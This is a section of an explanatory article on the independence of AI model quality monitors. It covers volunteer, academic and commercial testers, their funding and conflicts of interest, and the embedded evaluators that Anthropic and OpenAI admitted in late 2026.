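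Providers can also treat a test unusually without intending to. In the B3IT study, many endpoints behaved differently at temperature zero than their answers at very low temperatures would suggest. The researchers suspect that the software handles zero as a special case. A change to that handling could set off an alarm even though customers who use higher temperatures get the same answers as before.

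### Who pays and who can hold back results

MarginLab calls itself "an independent third party with no affiliation to frontier model providers", as quoted by FeedBagel. A tester's independence also depends on who pays for the tests, who can withhold an unwelcome result and who controls access to the model. MarginLab can publish a bad score without anyone's permission, but it depends on Anthropic for its subscription.

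Volunteers are often the hardest testers to influence, because someone who pays for a few requests a day has no customers to please and no contract that lets a company review the results. Their main weaknesses are a lack of money and time, as DailyBench shows, and they may have nobody to check their statistics.

Public money can pay for the development of better monitoring methods. The French national research agency funded the work on log probability tracking and B3IT, which also used computing time on a French public supercomputer. The researchers' acknowledgments list no AI company as a funder. But a grant usually pays for a study with an end date. Chauvin and colleagues followed endpoints for just over four months with one method and for 23 days with the other. That was enough to show that the methods worked, but customers would need longer monitoring to know what is happening now.

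Benchmarks also need continuing maintenance. Stanford CRFM's *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models (HELM)* announces that the university project, which is behind the tests DailyBench used, entered maintenance mode on June 1, 2026. Its *Maintenance Mode Policy* warns that tests may stop working as companies change their APIs or withdraw models, and that maintainers will deal with significant problems when they have time. Research with a university's name on it can still involve a conflict of interest. Several of the researchers who criticised Chatbot Arena in *The Leaderboard Illusion* worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard.

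Commercial trackers have a steadier income but also a product to sell. AI Stupid Level's *AI drift detection* offers free alerts for three models and sends an email when a watched model's coding score falls five points in a week. The company takes no money from model providers, so it has no obvious reason to hide declines, but it has a reason to find them because people are more likely to pay for alerts if models often get worse. In September 2026 it retracted 492 incidents, which shows that false reports of decline can go unnoticed for a long time, though the company found and published the fault itself.

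Arena has a more direct conflict of interest, because it sells evaluations to some of the companies whose models it ranks. It shares the results of tests on unreleased versions only with the company that made them, so that company in effect decides which of these results the public sees. The published scores are therefore a selection, even if the votes are honest.

Artificial Analysis is also a private firm. To judge its independence, readers need to know whether it sells services to the developers it ranks and whether those developers can see results before publication or delay them. If it does sell to them, it is more important that others can repeat its tests, though its scores would not necessarily be wrong.

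Epoch AI shows how a tester can limit the damage from a conflict of interest. OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has access to most of its problems, which could give its models an advantage. Epoch AI keeps some problems from OpenAI and can compare scores on those with scores on the rest. Epoch AI also says that, for its benchmark runs, it shares the code and publishes the prompt, answer and score for each question in a public viewer. Other researchers can then check the scoring for mistakes, though less fully for FrontierMath, because most of its problems have to stay secret.

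Whether a monitor takes money from developers matters, but so does whether outsiders can check its work. AI Stupid Level takes no money from developers but keeps its tasks private, so outsiders cannot repeat its tests in full. Epoch AI has taken OpenAI's money for one benchmark, but anyone can check much of its other work. For readers who cannot run the tests themselves, published answers and code may be better protection than a monitor's statement that it is independent.

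### Assessors inside the companies

In autumn 2026, the two largest American developers began giving selected outsiders access that no customer has. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that six staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, would have access similar to its employees'. It compared them to bank examiners who work inside a bank. Anthropic cannot veto the METR staff's reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other outside evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

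In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), OpenAI described its agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, which study how AI models behave and what happens inside them. Each works within a scope agreed with OpenAI. They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

These assessors have given up some independence in return for access. A volunteer with a subscription can publish a falling score right away but can only guess at the cause. Assessors who can read internal records might find the cause, but the company chose them and has a say in what they can publish. Redactions are easier to accept when a report states where they are and what kind of information they cover.

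Publication delays would matter more for reports about everyday quality than for most safety research. The bug that deleted Claude's earlier reasoning lasted 15 days. If an assessor had found it in the first week and waited a month to publish, Anthropic would have fixed it before customers read about it.

Neither arrangement seems designed for that kind of work. The assessors are mainly concerned with the risks that powerful models pose, and neither company has announced that the assessors will check whether customers are getting worse answers than they did last week. Employee-like access could still help with some disputes about quality. An assessor allowed to see the server settings might be able to check directly whether Anthropic reduces reasoning at busy hours, without paying for 3,000 runs. Outsiders would still want to make some of those runs, because settings show what the engineers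 intended, and several of the faults of 2025 and 2026 came from software that didn't work as intended.
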